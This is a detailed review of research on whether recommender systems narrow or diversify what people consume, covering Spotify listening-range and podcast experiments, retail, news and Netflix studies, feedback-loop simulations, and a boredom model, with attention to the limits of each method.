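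The differences were moderate. The chart shows them as log odds ratios on a scale that reaches 0.3 at most, so the odds that a play came from any one source differed between the groups by about a third or less. The chart covers only July 2019, so people who had always relied on their own libraries would look the same as people who had recently switched to them. Even a clear switch would not show whether the change in source or the change in variety came first, since a person who grows more curious about music might both search more and listen more widely.

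### Wide listeners stayed and subscribed

The researchers also looked at whether tens of millions of people who used Spotify in July 2018 had left or subscribed a year later. The table gives rates of leaving and subscribing in percentage points above or below the average for all users, and compares people who played similar numbers of songs.

| Users in July 2018 | Outcome a year later | Narrowest listeners | Widest listeners |
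|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | had left | +30 | +5 |
| Highly active subscribers | had left | +3 | −7 |
| Most active free users | had subscribed | +3 | +38 |

Among the most active free users, the difference in subscription rates is 35 points (30 in the slides). Among subscribers who listened a lot, range was more closely linked to staying than the number of songs played, although activity is traditionally the best predictor of who stays. Spotify depends on subscriptions, so differences this large give it a commercial reason to worry about narrow listening, whatever its effect on culture.

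The analysis adjusts only for how much people played. Anderson and colleagues suggest that wide listening and loyalty might both be signs of an engaged music lover. Age could also matter, since it was strongly related to range. Shared accounts could matter too, because a couple or family using one login would appear to listen widely and might be slower to cancel. A more direct explanation for free users is that those who want to jump between many kinds of music gain more from paying to remove the limits on choice.

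Anderson and colleagues observed that Spotify users who already listened widely tended to stay, but their analysis did not test the effect of offering variety to narrow listeners, which might make no difference or might drive them away. Later writers have sometimes left out this uncertainty. *Informational Health* (2024), a paper on reducing the risks of online information, refers to the analysis as showing that users "exposed to diverse information" are more likely to stay, and concludes that platforms have a long-term incentive to offer variety.

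### The experiment with decade playlists

The paper includes a randomised experiment on how generalists and specialists respond to different ways of ranking songs. It used seven playlists, *All Out 50s* to *All Out 10s*, each devoted to one decade. For one week, 540,000 users of the free version who opened one of these playlists got songs ranked by one of three methods. Each method picked 70 to 100 songs from a pool of more than 400, and the app played songs at random from the top of the ranking.

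The popularity method gave everyone the same ranking, with the most popular songs first. The relevance method ranked songs by how close they were to the listener's average position in the embedding. The learned method used a neural network trained on 6 million past plays. It predicted whether a person would finish a song, based on facts such as the person's country and favourite genres and the song's popularity.

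| Change of method | Listeners | Songs played | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From popularity to relevance | Generalists | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| From popularity to relevance | Specialists | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| From relevance to learned | Generalists | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| From relevance to learned | Specialists | +1.3% | −9.8% |

Ranking by similarity raised plays for both groups, but by more than twice as much for specialists. When the two steps are multiplied together, specialists played about 27% more songs with the learned method than with the popularity method and skipped about 7% fewer. Generalists played about 12% more and skipped about 6% more. Specialists are easier to please because most of what they like is close to their average.

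An engineer who judged a recommender by plays alone would thus find that recommending similar music increases plays, most of all among people who already listen to the narrowest range. A service could plausibly reinforce narrow habits this way without meaning to, but the experiment did not test whether that happens. The researchers assigned rankings to listeners at random and counted plays and skips, not the range of music people heard. A week inside one decade's playlist would also have been a poor place to look for a change in taste.

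Personalisation may even have reduced crowding and likeness in this setting. The popularity method favoured the same songs for everyone, while the relevance method gave a soul fan and a rock fan different parts of the 1970s, which would tend to spread plays over more songs and make the listeners less alike. Anderson and colleagues did not report either outcome.

### What later studies add

Lee, Jacoby and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, also applied the score to four weeks of listening in spring 2023 by 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Brazil and Germany. In all three countries, range widened from the teenage years, peaked in the late 20s and then shrank. It was also wider in more populous areas, where people in France and Brazil relied slightly less on algorithmic recommendations. In France, differences in age, income, education and other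 characteristics explained much of why range was wider in the largest areas. These results make it harder to treat a link between range and recommendations as cause and effect, because the same kinds of people may both listen more widely and use recommendations less. However, Lee and colleagues scored only chosen plays, so their study does not repeat the comparison with programmed listening.

Coavoux and Aussant found that streaming users in their French survey had wider tastes than non-users. They present this as evidence against a filter bubble, and add that the platforms increased the gap in diversity between social groups. But their comparison, like the panel study of people who switched to Spotify, can't separate the effect of recommendations from that of cheap access.

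*Follow the guides* (2021) gives a more direct reason to be cautious about the programmed category. In this study of Deezer, algorithmic and editorial recommendations sometimes had opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of user.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) wrongly says that Anderson and colleagues found, in the Spotify study, that *Discover Weekly* reduced genre diversity by 12% over six months. They reported no such figure, did not isolate *Discover Weekly* and ran no six-month test. They write in their slides, "Our analyses are correlational", and for causal evidence they point to the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues.

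## Personalised podcast suggestions on Spotify: a randomised experiment

In spring 2019, when Spotify was introducing music subscribers to podcasts, it ran a randomised experiment that Holtz and colleagues analysed. Spotify's records of chosen and programmed plays could not show whether recommendations narrow listening or whether people turn to them when they want more of the same. The experiment could test the effect of recommendations because Spotify randomly assigned people to see either personalised suggestions or a list of popular podcasts. Personalised suggestions led more people to play podcasts. Among those who played podcasts, people given personalised suggestions heard a narrower range of categories and their listening had less in common with each other's, but as a group they spread their plays more evenly over the podcasts on offer.

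### Two versions of the same shelf

The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. On the app's Home screen, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try", second from the top. For 405,401 of them, a neural network chose the podcasts by predicting which ones they would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own gender, age group and country. The row otherwise looked the same for both groups.

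The popularity list was therefore slightly personalised too, since a 27-year-old woman in Norway and a 50-year-old man in Mexico could see different podcasts. This means the experiment compares a lot of personalisation with a little.

Spotify had sorted all its users into 10,000 groups using a scrambled form of their usernames, and it randomly assigned whole groups, rather than individuals, to one list or the other. People in the same group had been through the same earlier Spotify tests, so the researchers allowed for similar behaviour within groups when they calculated margins of error. The two sets of people matched closely on age, gender and how long they had been on Spotify.

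### Measuring range by category

Holtz and colleagues measured how varied each person's podcast listening was with Shannon entropy. This is the sum of −s × log(s) over thirteen podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime, and news and politics, where s is the share of the person's plays in each category. They used natural logarithms, so their scores are about 0.69 times the base 2 scores for the same listening. A listener who splits their plays 50/50 between two categories scores 0.693, and one who splits them 80/20 scores 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.500. Scores range from 0 for someone who plays only one category to 2.565 for someone who plays all thirteen equally.

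Podcasts can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. One episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, therefore gives a listener an entropy score of 1.386, while one episode each of two single-category podcasts gives only 0.693. In the popularity group, people who played any podcast averaged about 1.6 plays in the two weeks, so their scores depended heavily on how the makers had tagged the podcasts. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people playing podcasts with fewer tags. They argue that these podcasts are also likely to cover fewer subjects.

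### What personalisation changed

| Measure | Popularity list | Personalised list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who played any podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.3% |
| Podcast plays per person | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Average entropy of those who played any | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient of the 1,000 most played podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −0.050 |

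The 28.9% rise in plays amounts to only about 22 extra plays per 1,000 people. It came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened with either list played slightly fewer podcasts when the list was personalised.

The fall in entropy is moderate, about the same as if a listener went from splitting plays 69/31 between two categories to splitting them 76/24.

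To measure how much listeners differed from one another, the researchers compared each person's mix of categories with the average mix of everyone in the same group who played a podcast, using the cosine of the angle between the two. In their summary they call this "aggregate" diversity, but it measures how far individuals are from the average, not how widely the audience's plays are spread. The printed formula cannot give a result above 0.723 with thirteen categories, so the reported 0.753 must come from a slightly different formula. In any sensible version, a higher score still means that listeners are less alike.

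The Gini coefficient comes closer to measuring collective diversity. It is 0 if all podcasts get the same number of plays and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of them. The fall from 0.692 to 0.642 means that less popular podcasts got a larger share of the plays. Personalisation reduced crowding in this experiment, as one would expect when the alternative is to show everyone in a demographic group the same ten hits.

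### Why it matters who counts as a listener

More than nine in ten people in the experiment played no podcasts, so their entropy was zero. If the average includes them, personalisation appears to widen listening by 21%, mostly because more people tried podcasts and some of the zeros became higher scores.

The fall of 11.5% leaves out the people who played nothing, which creates another problem, because randomisation made the two full groups comparable but the people who chose to listen in each group may differ. Suppose 100 people see the popularity list, and five keen listeners play podcasts and score 0.7 each. Another 100 see the personalised list. Five equally keen listeners also score 0.7 each, and two additional, more cautious people each play one single-category podcast and score 0. The average among listeners falls from 0.7 to 0.5, although personalisation has not narrowed anyone's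 listening.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2020, Holtz and colleagues warned that, for this reason, the fall could not be read as an effect on individual users, although their abstract said that personalisation had "decreased" diversity. That version used principal stratification to study the number of plays, and the later version also applies it to entropy. The method divides people into those who would have played a podcast with either list, those who would have played one only with the personalised list, and those who would have played none. Each person saw only one list, so the researchers could not observe anyone's type directly. They estimated the probability of each type from age, gender and account age, and used these probabilities as weights. For people who would have listened with either list, they estimate that personalisation lowered entropy by 11.3% (95% confidence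 interval 10.0% to 12.3%).

That is nearly the same as the raw difference, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because age, gender and account age barely predict who plays a podcast, so weighting by them can't change the result much. The method also assumes that the personalised list put off nobody who would have tried a popular podcast, and that people of different types would behave alike if they shared those three traits.

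If the people who would have listened anyway had kept their average of 0.620, the newcomers would have had to average about 0.35 to bring the overall figure down to 0.549. New listeners could have been little more than half as varied as the others, but that would be a large gap. Some real narrowing therefore seems likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Effects elsewhere in the app and after the trial

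The two lists differed only on the Home screen, so Holtz and colleagues looked for changes in what people played from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library.

| Change with the personalised list | Plays from Home | Plays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast plays per person | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy of those who played any | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Difference between listeners | +14.0% | no significant change |

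The researchers suggest that personalised recommendations may affect what people look for on their own, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the change. The row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so a person who liked the first episode of a suggested podcast may well have gone to search or their library for the second. Plays from outside the row would then include podcasts that the row had introduced. The 3.3% fall in entropy also comes from comparing different sets of listeners, and Holtz and colleagues did not apply their correction to it.

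Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until 17 July. The differences in plays, range and likeness shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared. They conclude that people go back to their usual habits when personalised suggestions stop, and that a company that dislikes the results can change course. If they are right, the suggestions may not do lasting damage to taste.

But Spotify was changing the app during those weeks. It removed the row after the trial and in late May gave everyone the personalised version, though lower on the screen. From then on, people who had seen the popularity list also got personalised suggestions, so the gap between the groups could close even if nobody went back to old habits. Only the weeks before that are a fair test of whether the effects lasted, and two weeks of suggestions is a short time to form a habit.

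### How far the result applies to songs

A podcast listener may play one show for months, while Spotify's subscribers played about 25 songs a day in the same year. When someone has never played a podcast, Spotify has to guess from their music what to suggest, whereas a music recommender can use years of a person's plays. Thirteen broad categories are also much coarser than an embedding of songs.

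Spotify also drew up both lists from data collected before the trial and did not update them, so nobody's plays changed their later suggestions. If that kind of feedback makes narrowing worse over time, a two-week trial with fixed lists would not show it. On the other hand, the neural network was designed only to get people to play podcasts, and a service that also wanted variety could have designed it differently.

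### What happened in shops, news and films

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; journal version 2019) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, most of the 1.14 million visitors saw no recommendations, about a tenth saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, and about another tenth saw a panel of products that people who bought it had also bought. Both panels used collaborative filtering.

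Sales became more concentrated with either panel. With the panel based on purchases, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. The range of products each person bought hardly changed overall, but it widened for films. Lee and Hosanagar explain both results by looking at which film genres people bought together. Shoppers who saw the panel bought across more genres, but they tended to choose the same ones, and comedy took a much larger share of sales. Less popular products sold more than before but lost market share because popular ones gained more.

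The finding about individuals is weaker than the one about total sales. Fewer than 17,000 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought one item. Lee and Hosanagar measured each buyer's range with a Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue. Buying two or three products out of thousands is always very concentrated, so almost everyone scores about 0.998 and the scores can't vary much.

In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021, first circulated in 2019), Claussen, Peukert and Sen compared a recommender system with a human editor at a large German news site. For more than 20 weeks from December 2017, the site randomly decided at each visit whether the system or the editor would choose the fourth article on the homepage, so each reader could see both versions. The system picked from about 80 articles that the editor had already put on the homepage, and it relied more on a reader's past clicks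 as these built up.

The recommender raised the topic concentration of a reader's clicks in the personalised slot by 6% on the Herfindahl index. The average score was already high, at about 7,500 out of 10,000, equivalent to splitting clicks roughly 85/15 between two topics. The effect was small at first and grew as people visited more often, though by less and less. Readers with narrower habits before the experiment narrowed the most. This is better evidence of gradual reinforcement than the podcast trial can give, although political and sports news may work differently from music. Claussen and colleagues did not report whether readers as a group concentrated on fewer topics or became more alike.

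*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender system with an older or simpler one. All six researchers had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors. They built a statistical model of what two million American users watched over 35 days, with about 7,000 titles to choose from. They checked the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually watched. The researchers then used the model to simulate the alternative recommenders, without testing them on real users.

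| Replacement for Netflix's current system | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Herfindahl index of all viewing | Gini coefficient of all viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, a method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

A popularity list would thus reduce viewing on Netflix and concentrate the audience on fewer titles. The older form of personalisation would concentrate it nearly as much, so personalisation does not always spread an audience across more titles. Zielnicki and colleagues did not report how wide a range each person would watch, so their study does not show whether recommendations narrow individual taste.

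### Why the results point in different directions

Lee and Hosanagar write that it is worth asking "relative to what" when studying the effect of recommenders. They compared their recommenders with no recommendations, and rejected a list of bestsellers as the comparison because it would be irrelevant to someone looking at a particular product. Holtz and colleagues used a list of that kind as their comparison.

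Whether personalisation makes listeners more or less alike depends on what it is compared with, as the four listeners and four pieces from the start show. Suppose a personalised system leads two people to play A and B and the other two to play C and D. With a popularity list, all four would play A and B, so personalisation spreads the audience's plays and makes listeners less alike, as in the podcast experiment. With no recommender, each person would play a different single piece, so the same personalised system widens each person's range and makes listeners more alike.

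Different measures of concentration can also give different results for the same viewing. In the Netflix simulation, the popularity list raised the Herfindahl index by 42.5% but left the Gini coefficient almost unchanged. This can happen because the Herfindahl index reacts strongly to the largest titles, while the Gini coefficient reflects inequality across the whole catalogue. Suppose there are ten titles. If one gets half the plays and the other nine share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and the Herfindahl index is 0.278. If five titles share 90% of the plays equally and the other five share 10% equally, the Gini coefficient is still 0.4, but the Herfindahl index is 0.164.

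| Study | Personalised system compared with | Individual range | Spread of the whole audience | Difference between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | popular podcasts in the person's demographic group | narrower | wider | larger |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail | no recommendations | little change, wider for films | narrower | not measured directly |
| Claussen and colleagues, news | an editor's choice, the same for everyone | narrower | not reported | not reported |
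| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix | the most popular titles | not reported | wider by Herfindahl index, unchanged by Gini | not reported |

The two studies that found personalisation narrowed individuals' choices compared it with a list aimed at many people. Ten popular podcasts will usually include some comedy, news and crime, and an editor's homepage has to serve readers with different interests. A personalised list can leave out whatever the user seems unlikely to choose. This may explain the narrowing, though neither study tested whether the variety of the lists caused it.

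The podcast experiment compared personalised suggestions with a list of ten hits for people of the same age group, gender and country. That list is roughly what a commercial radio station offers its target audience, so the experiment is a better guide for critics who think music streaming has replaced radio than for those who think it has replaced browsing in a shop. It is still a loose guide, because a station plays its hits whether or not the listener picks them, while most people in the experiment ignored both lists.

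## Simulating years of recommendation

The podcast trial used fixed suggestions for two weeks, so it could not show whether a small effect in one month grows over several years as a service retrains its recommender. Experiments rarely follow this feedback loop because companies seldom run long tests. Even in a longer trial, the test group's choices would affect the comparison group's recommendations if the service trained one recommender on everybody's plays.

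Researchers therefore create artificial listeners, let a real algorithm recommend music to them and retrain it on their choices. They can rerun the same two years with one thing changed, which no company can do with its customers. But they have to decide how the artificial listeners choose music when they ignore the recommendations, and the results can depend heavily on that rule.

Suppose artist A starts with 60 plays and artist B with 40, and there are 100 new plays every month. Half of these follow a recommender that always suggests the more popular artist, and half are people's own choices. If people's own choices always split 60 to 40, A gets 80 new plays a month and has 79% of all plays after two years. If the recommender stays the same but people's own choices split in proportion to each artist's total plays so far, A has 70% after one month, 75% after two and 91% after two years.

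### How the simulation works

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated online shopping in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, and in February 2026 they released a revised version that added music. The music data cover 9,254 artists and 366 users of Last.fm, a site that logs what its members play. The shopping data are purchase histories that Amazon customers shared with researchers, and the items are product categories such as coffee.

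The recommender starts with six months of real records, using four months for training, one for tuning the settings and one for testing accuracy. The simulation then covers 24 months, one day at a time.

Each simulated person makes as many choices on a given day as the real person made on that day. For each choice, the person takes a recommendation with probability η (eta), which the team calls the adoption rate. When they do, the system lists the 20 artists with the highest scores for that person, and the person picks one at random, with higher-scoring artists more likely to be picked. Otherwise the person chooses alone. At the end of each month the system retrains on the choices made so far, including the simulated ones. In the second year it uses only the latest 12 months plus the original real data.

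The team ran the simulation five times for each combination of eight recommender algorithms and with η set to 0 (nobody follows recommendations), 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (everybody always follows them). Because the number of plays is taken from the real data, simulated listeners can't react to good recommendations by listening more, as people did when they took up Spotify.

The 2025 version explains how people choose alone. They pick from a limited set of items they are assumed to know about: 40% are items popular with everyone, 40% are the person's own most frequent choices and 20% are random items that are new to the person. Each item i has a utility V, a number for how attractive it is to that person:

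V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here, s is how often everyone has chosen the item, G is how unevenly the person spreads their own choices, λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and c is the person's average number of choices. The chance of picking an item with utility V is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ (tau) controls how adventurous the person is. If two items have utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 98% of the time when τ is 0.25, 73% when τ is 1 and 55% when τ is 5. In the 2026 version, each person has their own τ, estimated from how quickly they took up new items in the real data.

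The value c is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which one the person picks. Nothing else in the formula represents what kind of music a person likes. A fado lover and a techno fan with equally uneven habits would have the same odds of picking any artist they both know. Their tastes differ only because they have different past favourites to choose from.

### Gini and Jaccard

The team measures how evenly plays are spread across artists with the Gini coefficient, which the podcast and Netflix studies also used. The calculation adds up the differences in plays between every pair of artists, counting each pair twice, then divides the total by twice the average number of plays times the square of the number of artists. For three artists with 4, 1 and 1 plays, the differences are 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 12 when each pair is counted twice. The average is 2, so the Gini coefficient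 is 12 / (2 × 2 × 9), or 0.33. If each artist has 2 plays, it is 0.

For collective diversity, the researchers add up everybody's plays and apply the formula to all 9,254 artists. For individual diversity, they apply it only to the artists that the person has played. A low individual score means that the person plays those artists about equally often, however few there are. Someone who plays a single artist all year scores 0, the best possible score. Someone who has played three artists twice each also scores 0, but if that person tries a fourth artist once, the score rises to 0.11, which counts as less diverse listening.

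The Jaccard index measures how alike two people's listening is by dividing the number of artists both have played by the number that at least one of them has played. If one person has played Björk, Fela Kuti and Nina Simone, and another has played Björk, Nina Simone and Radiohead, they share two artists out of four, so the index is 0.5. It ignores how often each person played each artist. The team averages the index over all pairs of users.

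### Results for shopping and for music

The table compares higher adoption rates with lower ones at the end of the 24 months, and the end of the simulation with its beginning.

| Measure | Comparison | Amazon purchases | Last.fm listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly each person spreads their choices | Higher adoption | little change, slightly more even for some algorithms | much more even for all eight algorithms |
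| How evenly each person spreads their choices | Over 24 months | steadily less even | less even, mostly in the early months |
| How evenly all choices together are spread | Higher adoption | generally less even | small changes that depend on the algorithm |
| How evenly all choices together are spread | Over 24 months | less even, then levelling off | less even, then levelling off |
| Likeness between users | Higher adoption | more than doubled for three algorithms | from a slight fall to a 15% rise |
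| Likeness between users | Over 24 months | rose markedly, then levelled off | almost unchanged |

The Amazon results come close to what many critics fear. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee, the best-selling category in the team's example, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. The three algorithms that concentrated demand most, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2, also made shoppers most alike.

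The music results are milder. The collective Gini coefficient was often highest at middling adoption rates, but it never changed much. ItemKNN, a simple algorithm that recommends artists whose listeners resemble those of the artists a person already plays, did best. When everybody followed its recommendations, each person's listening became more even, plays spread over more artists, and listeners became very slightly less alike.

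The team attributes much of the difference between shopping and music to the data. The Last.fm listeners chose among thousands of artists, so they had few shared favourites for the recommender to reinforce. The small sample probably adds to this, because 366 people can't overlap much on 9,254 artists. A service with hundreds of millions of users has far more data on what people have in common, and could behave more like the Amazon simulation.

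### Does listening narrow over time?

In the 2025 version, Barlacchi and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop makes individuals' choices more diverse and the whole market less so, as in the example of four users and four pieces. The 2026 version revises the claim about individuals and calls their gain in diversity "illusory", because individual diversity falls with every algorithm, for both shopping and music, when the team holds the adoption rate fixed and follows people month by month.

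But evenness falls at every adoption rate, including 0, where the recommender can't be the cause because nobody follows its recommendations. It also falls at much the same pace at each rate. Following recommendations more often made people's listening more even from the start, and this advantage remained as evenness declined for everyone.

Datta and colleagues studied the switch to Spotify using difference-in-differences, which here would mean subtracting the decline at η = 0 from the decline at the other rates. Since the curves are nearly parallel, this would leave little decline to attribute to the recommender. Recommendations failed to stop the decline in these simulations, but the result doesn't show that they caused it, so it gives little support to the critics' claim that recommenders narrow a person's taste year by year.

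Part of the decline may come from how the individual score is calculated. It uses a person's whole history, and play counts become more unequal as a history grows, even if habits stay the same. Suppose a listener alternates between a favourite band and an artist they have never heard before, choosing a new artist each time. After 4 plays, the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0.17. After 40 plays, the favourite has 20 plays, twenty other artists have one each, and the coefficient is 0.45. The listener has discovered 18 more artists without changing their habits, but their listening now scores as much less diverse.

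The rule for how simulated listeners choose without recommendations could be another cause. In the 2025 formula, popularity has a stronger effect on people whose habits are already uneven, and 40% of the options are the person's own past favourites. A person who slightly favours a few items will probably pick them again, which makes their habits more uneven and strengthens the effect of popularity the next month. This is also a feedback loop, but it doesn't depend on a streaming service. Real listeners may well have loops like this, but we can't learn from the simulation how strong they are, because the researchers chose the rule.

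### Familiar artists in a new order

In the team's most favourable music result, listening became more even as people relied more on recommendations, but the team warns that this doesn't mean they explored more. If a person's plays of three artists go from 4, 1 and 1 to 2, 2 and 2, their Gini coefficient drops from 0.33 to 0 even though they haven't discovered any new artists.

The researchers counted how many people played each artist before and after two simulated years in which everybody followed recommendations. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from people who already played them. With SpectralCF, the number of listeners per artist hardly changed for popular or little-known artists, so the researchers concluded that people had only shifted their listening among artists they already knew. With ItemKNN, some little-known artists did find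 new listeners.

However, SpectralCF is a poor guide to what a music service would do, because a service that tested the eight algorithms for accuracy would not pick it. Fewer than one in ten of its top ten suggestions for Last.fm users were artists the person played in the test month, compared with between five and six in ten for ItemKNN and about seven in ten for the most accurate algorithms.

Most people mainly replay artists they like, so an algorithm can score well on this test by suggesting those artists. Someone who uses recommendations to find unfamiliar music might want the suggestions that count as mistakes on the test.

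Counting new artists separately from how evenly people spread their listening would answer the question more directly. Datta and colleagues measured both for people who took up Spotify, so their evidence of wider listening is stronger than the simulation's, though it isn't specific to recommendations.

### Earlier and later simulations

Researchers have used simulations to warn about the feedback loop since the 2010s. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt used the term algorithmic confounding for what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour that its own past recommendations influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software toolkit for such simulations, describes how theirs worked. Each simulated user had a true utility for every item but knew it only imperfectly, picked one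 item from a ranked list at each step and paid more attention to the top of the list. The three researchers compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that kept retraining on users' choices.

With the loop running, users became more alike than they would have been if everyone had received the recommendations that suited them best, and they were no better off for it. Ideal recommendations would also lead people with similar tastes to play similar things, so Chaney and colleagues count only the similarity beyond that, which makes the comparison unusually strict. It is possible only in a simulation, where people's true utilities are known.

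In 2020 Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with several algorithms. They reported that it increased popularity bias, reduced the variety of recommended items and made users more alike, and that these effects were stronger for users in the minority group. Barlacchi and colleagues adapted their utility formula from this line of work.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated 50 rounds of recommending and retraining with eight personalised algorithms and a popularity list. One of their four datasets was Amazon music ratings, with 10,631 users and 8,594 items after filtering. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 suggestions and nearly always liked it. Users never chose anything outside the list, so the set-up resembles an adoption rate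 of 1 and probably exaggerates the recommender's influence.

Nearly every algorithm in their simulations concentrated choices on fewer items over time. On the music data, one algorithm spread choices more widely at first, then concentrated them. Items gather ratings in any growing dataset, and the researchers allowed for this. On one of the other datasets, recommending at random would have given each item about one extra rating per round, but the popularity of the recommended items grew much faster than that. Re-ranking the suggestions to favour less popular items had a lasting effect only when the researchers gave it a lot of weight, and it worked less well on some of the sparser data.

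Holzleitner and colleagues also describe two older studies that help explain the mixed results. In 2015 Jannach and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on film and music data and found that some with similar accuracy differed greatly in how much they favoured popular items. In 2020 Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues found that the more people relied on recommendations, the less diverse their consumption became. This finding is closer to Barlacchi's shopping results than to the music results.

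*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that in a Netflix experiment, improving the recommender for 8.5 million users moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. This is a reason to doubt that recommenders must concentrate an audience. People also watched more and relied more on recommendations, whereas in Barlacchi's shopping simulation, relying more on recommendations generally went with more concentration. The Netflix researchers' explanation is that a better system can learn more from limited data about each person, so it doesn't have to fall back on what is popular.

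The Netflix and simulation results can both be right, because Netflix compared a better recommender with a worse one, while the simulations compare more and less use of the same recommender. But they suggest that textbook algorithms trained on a few hundred or a few thousand people may overstate how much a mature service favours hits. The Netflix experiment covers films and series, which people replay less often than songs.

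### When accurate recommendations become boring

Barlacchi's 2025 formula has no term for boredom, so simulated listeners can play the same favourites for two years without tiring of them. Samsun Knight, of the University of Toronto's business school, built a mathematical model around boredom, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He got the idea partly from Spotify, which kept recommending songs he had loved at first until he couldn't stand them.

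The model assumes that enjoyment depends on a work's quality and on how familiar the listener is with its style. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, a summary of the article, Knight contrasts this with a 1988 economic theory in which more familiarity always increases enjoyment. In his version, enjoyment follows an upside-down U, because some exposure helps people appreciate a style and too much makes it stale. He takes this shape from older psychological research on novelty and repetition. When a listener takes a break from a style, familiarity fades and enjoyment recovers.

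A curator, which can be software or a person, decides what the listener hears and tries to maximise engagement. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes the two curators Knight studied. One mistakes engagement for quality and doesn't account for the way its recommendations change how familiar a style is. The other accounts for this effect but plans only for the short term. Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials, with no human listeners, to check his proofs.

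The curator that mistakes engagement for quality eventually stops trying new things. Suppose a listener would rate a good style 8 out of 10 when it is fresh and 5 when it is overplayed, and would always rate a mediocre style 5. The curator plays the good style until its rating falls to 5, concludes that both styles deserve a 5, and switches between them. The listener gets 5 every day. If the curator rested the good style every other day, and one day's rest were enough to make it fresh again, the listener would get 8 and 5 in turn, averaging 6.5. The curator never discovers this schedule because its prediction of 5 is always correct. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

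A far-sighted curator would accept low engagement for a while. If a listener would rate an unfamiliar style 3 at first and 8 after twenty hearings, a curator that judges it after five will drop it. Knight says that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while tastes take years or decades to develop. His short-horizon curator explores too little for this reason, even though it has a perfect model of how familiarity works.

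In the model, a moderate amount of error helps. A less precise recommender sometimes plays an unfamiliar style, which the listener may learn to like, and sometimes leaves out an overplayed favourite, which gives the listener a break from it. Too much error hurts, because the recommendations no longer reflect the listener's taste. Knight recommends that services run longer tests, track how often each listener has heard a style and deliberately explore more than short-term results would justify. Despite the title of his summary, these remedies don't require a bad recommender.

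The result follows from the model's assumptions, so its relevance depends on how well they fit music listening. The upside-down U is plausible for a single song, since people do get sick of songs, but it is less obvious for a whole genre, since many people have listened to jazz or metal for decades without tiring of it. The best amount of error would also depend on how quickly familiarity builds and fades, which the model does not estimate from listening data. Dolan reports that testing the model on real people would take years, though researchers could compare streaming records from before and after services introduced precise recommendations to see whether listeners became bored faster.

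The model also gives the curator control over everything the listener hears. Knight illustrates the danger with hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. He argues that a modern algorithm would have tested it on fans of disco and funk, found low engagement and dropped it. But human gatekeepers also rejected hip-hop, and he notes that even Black radio stations avoided it for years after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979. It spread anyway because people could hear it at parties and on records. Listeners today also find music through friends, radio and social media, so a cautious recommender could keep a new genre from them only if it displaced those sources.

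## Which artists Spotify recommends: the case of Australian music

Australian musicians worry that software trained on worldwide listening leaves them out in their own country. In 2025 Will Page, once Spotify's chief economist, reported for the Australia Institute, a think tank, that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia had fallen by 30% between 2021 and 2024. The number also fell in the lower half of that list, according to The Point (2025), so the decline wasn't limited to the biggest stars. Page blamed the streaming services' algorithms, but the count alone can't show whether they caused the decline or listeners turned to foreign music on their own.

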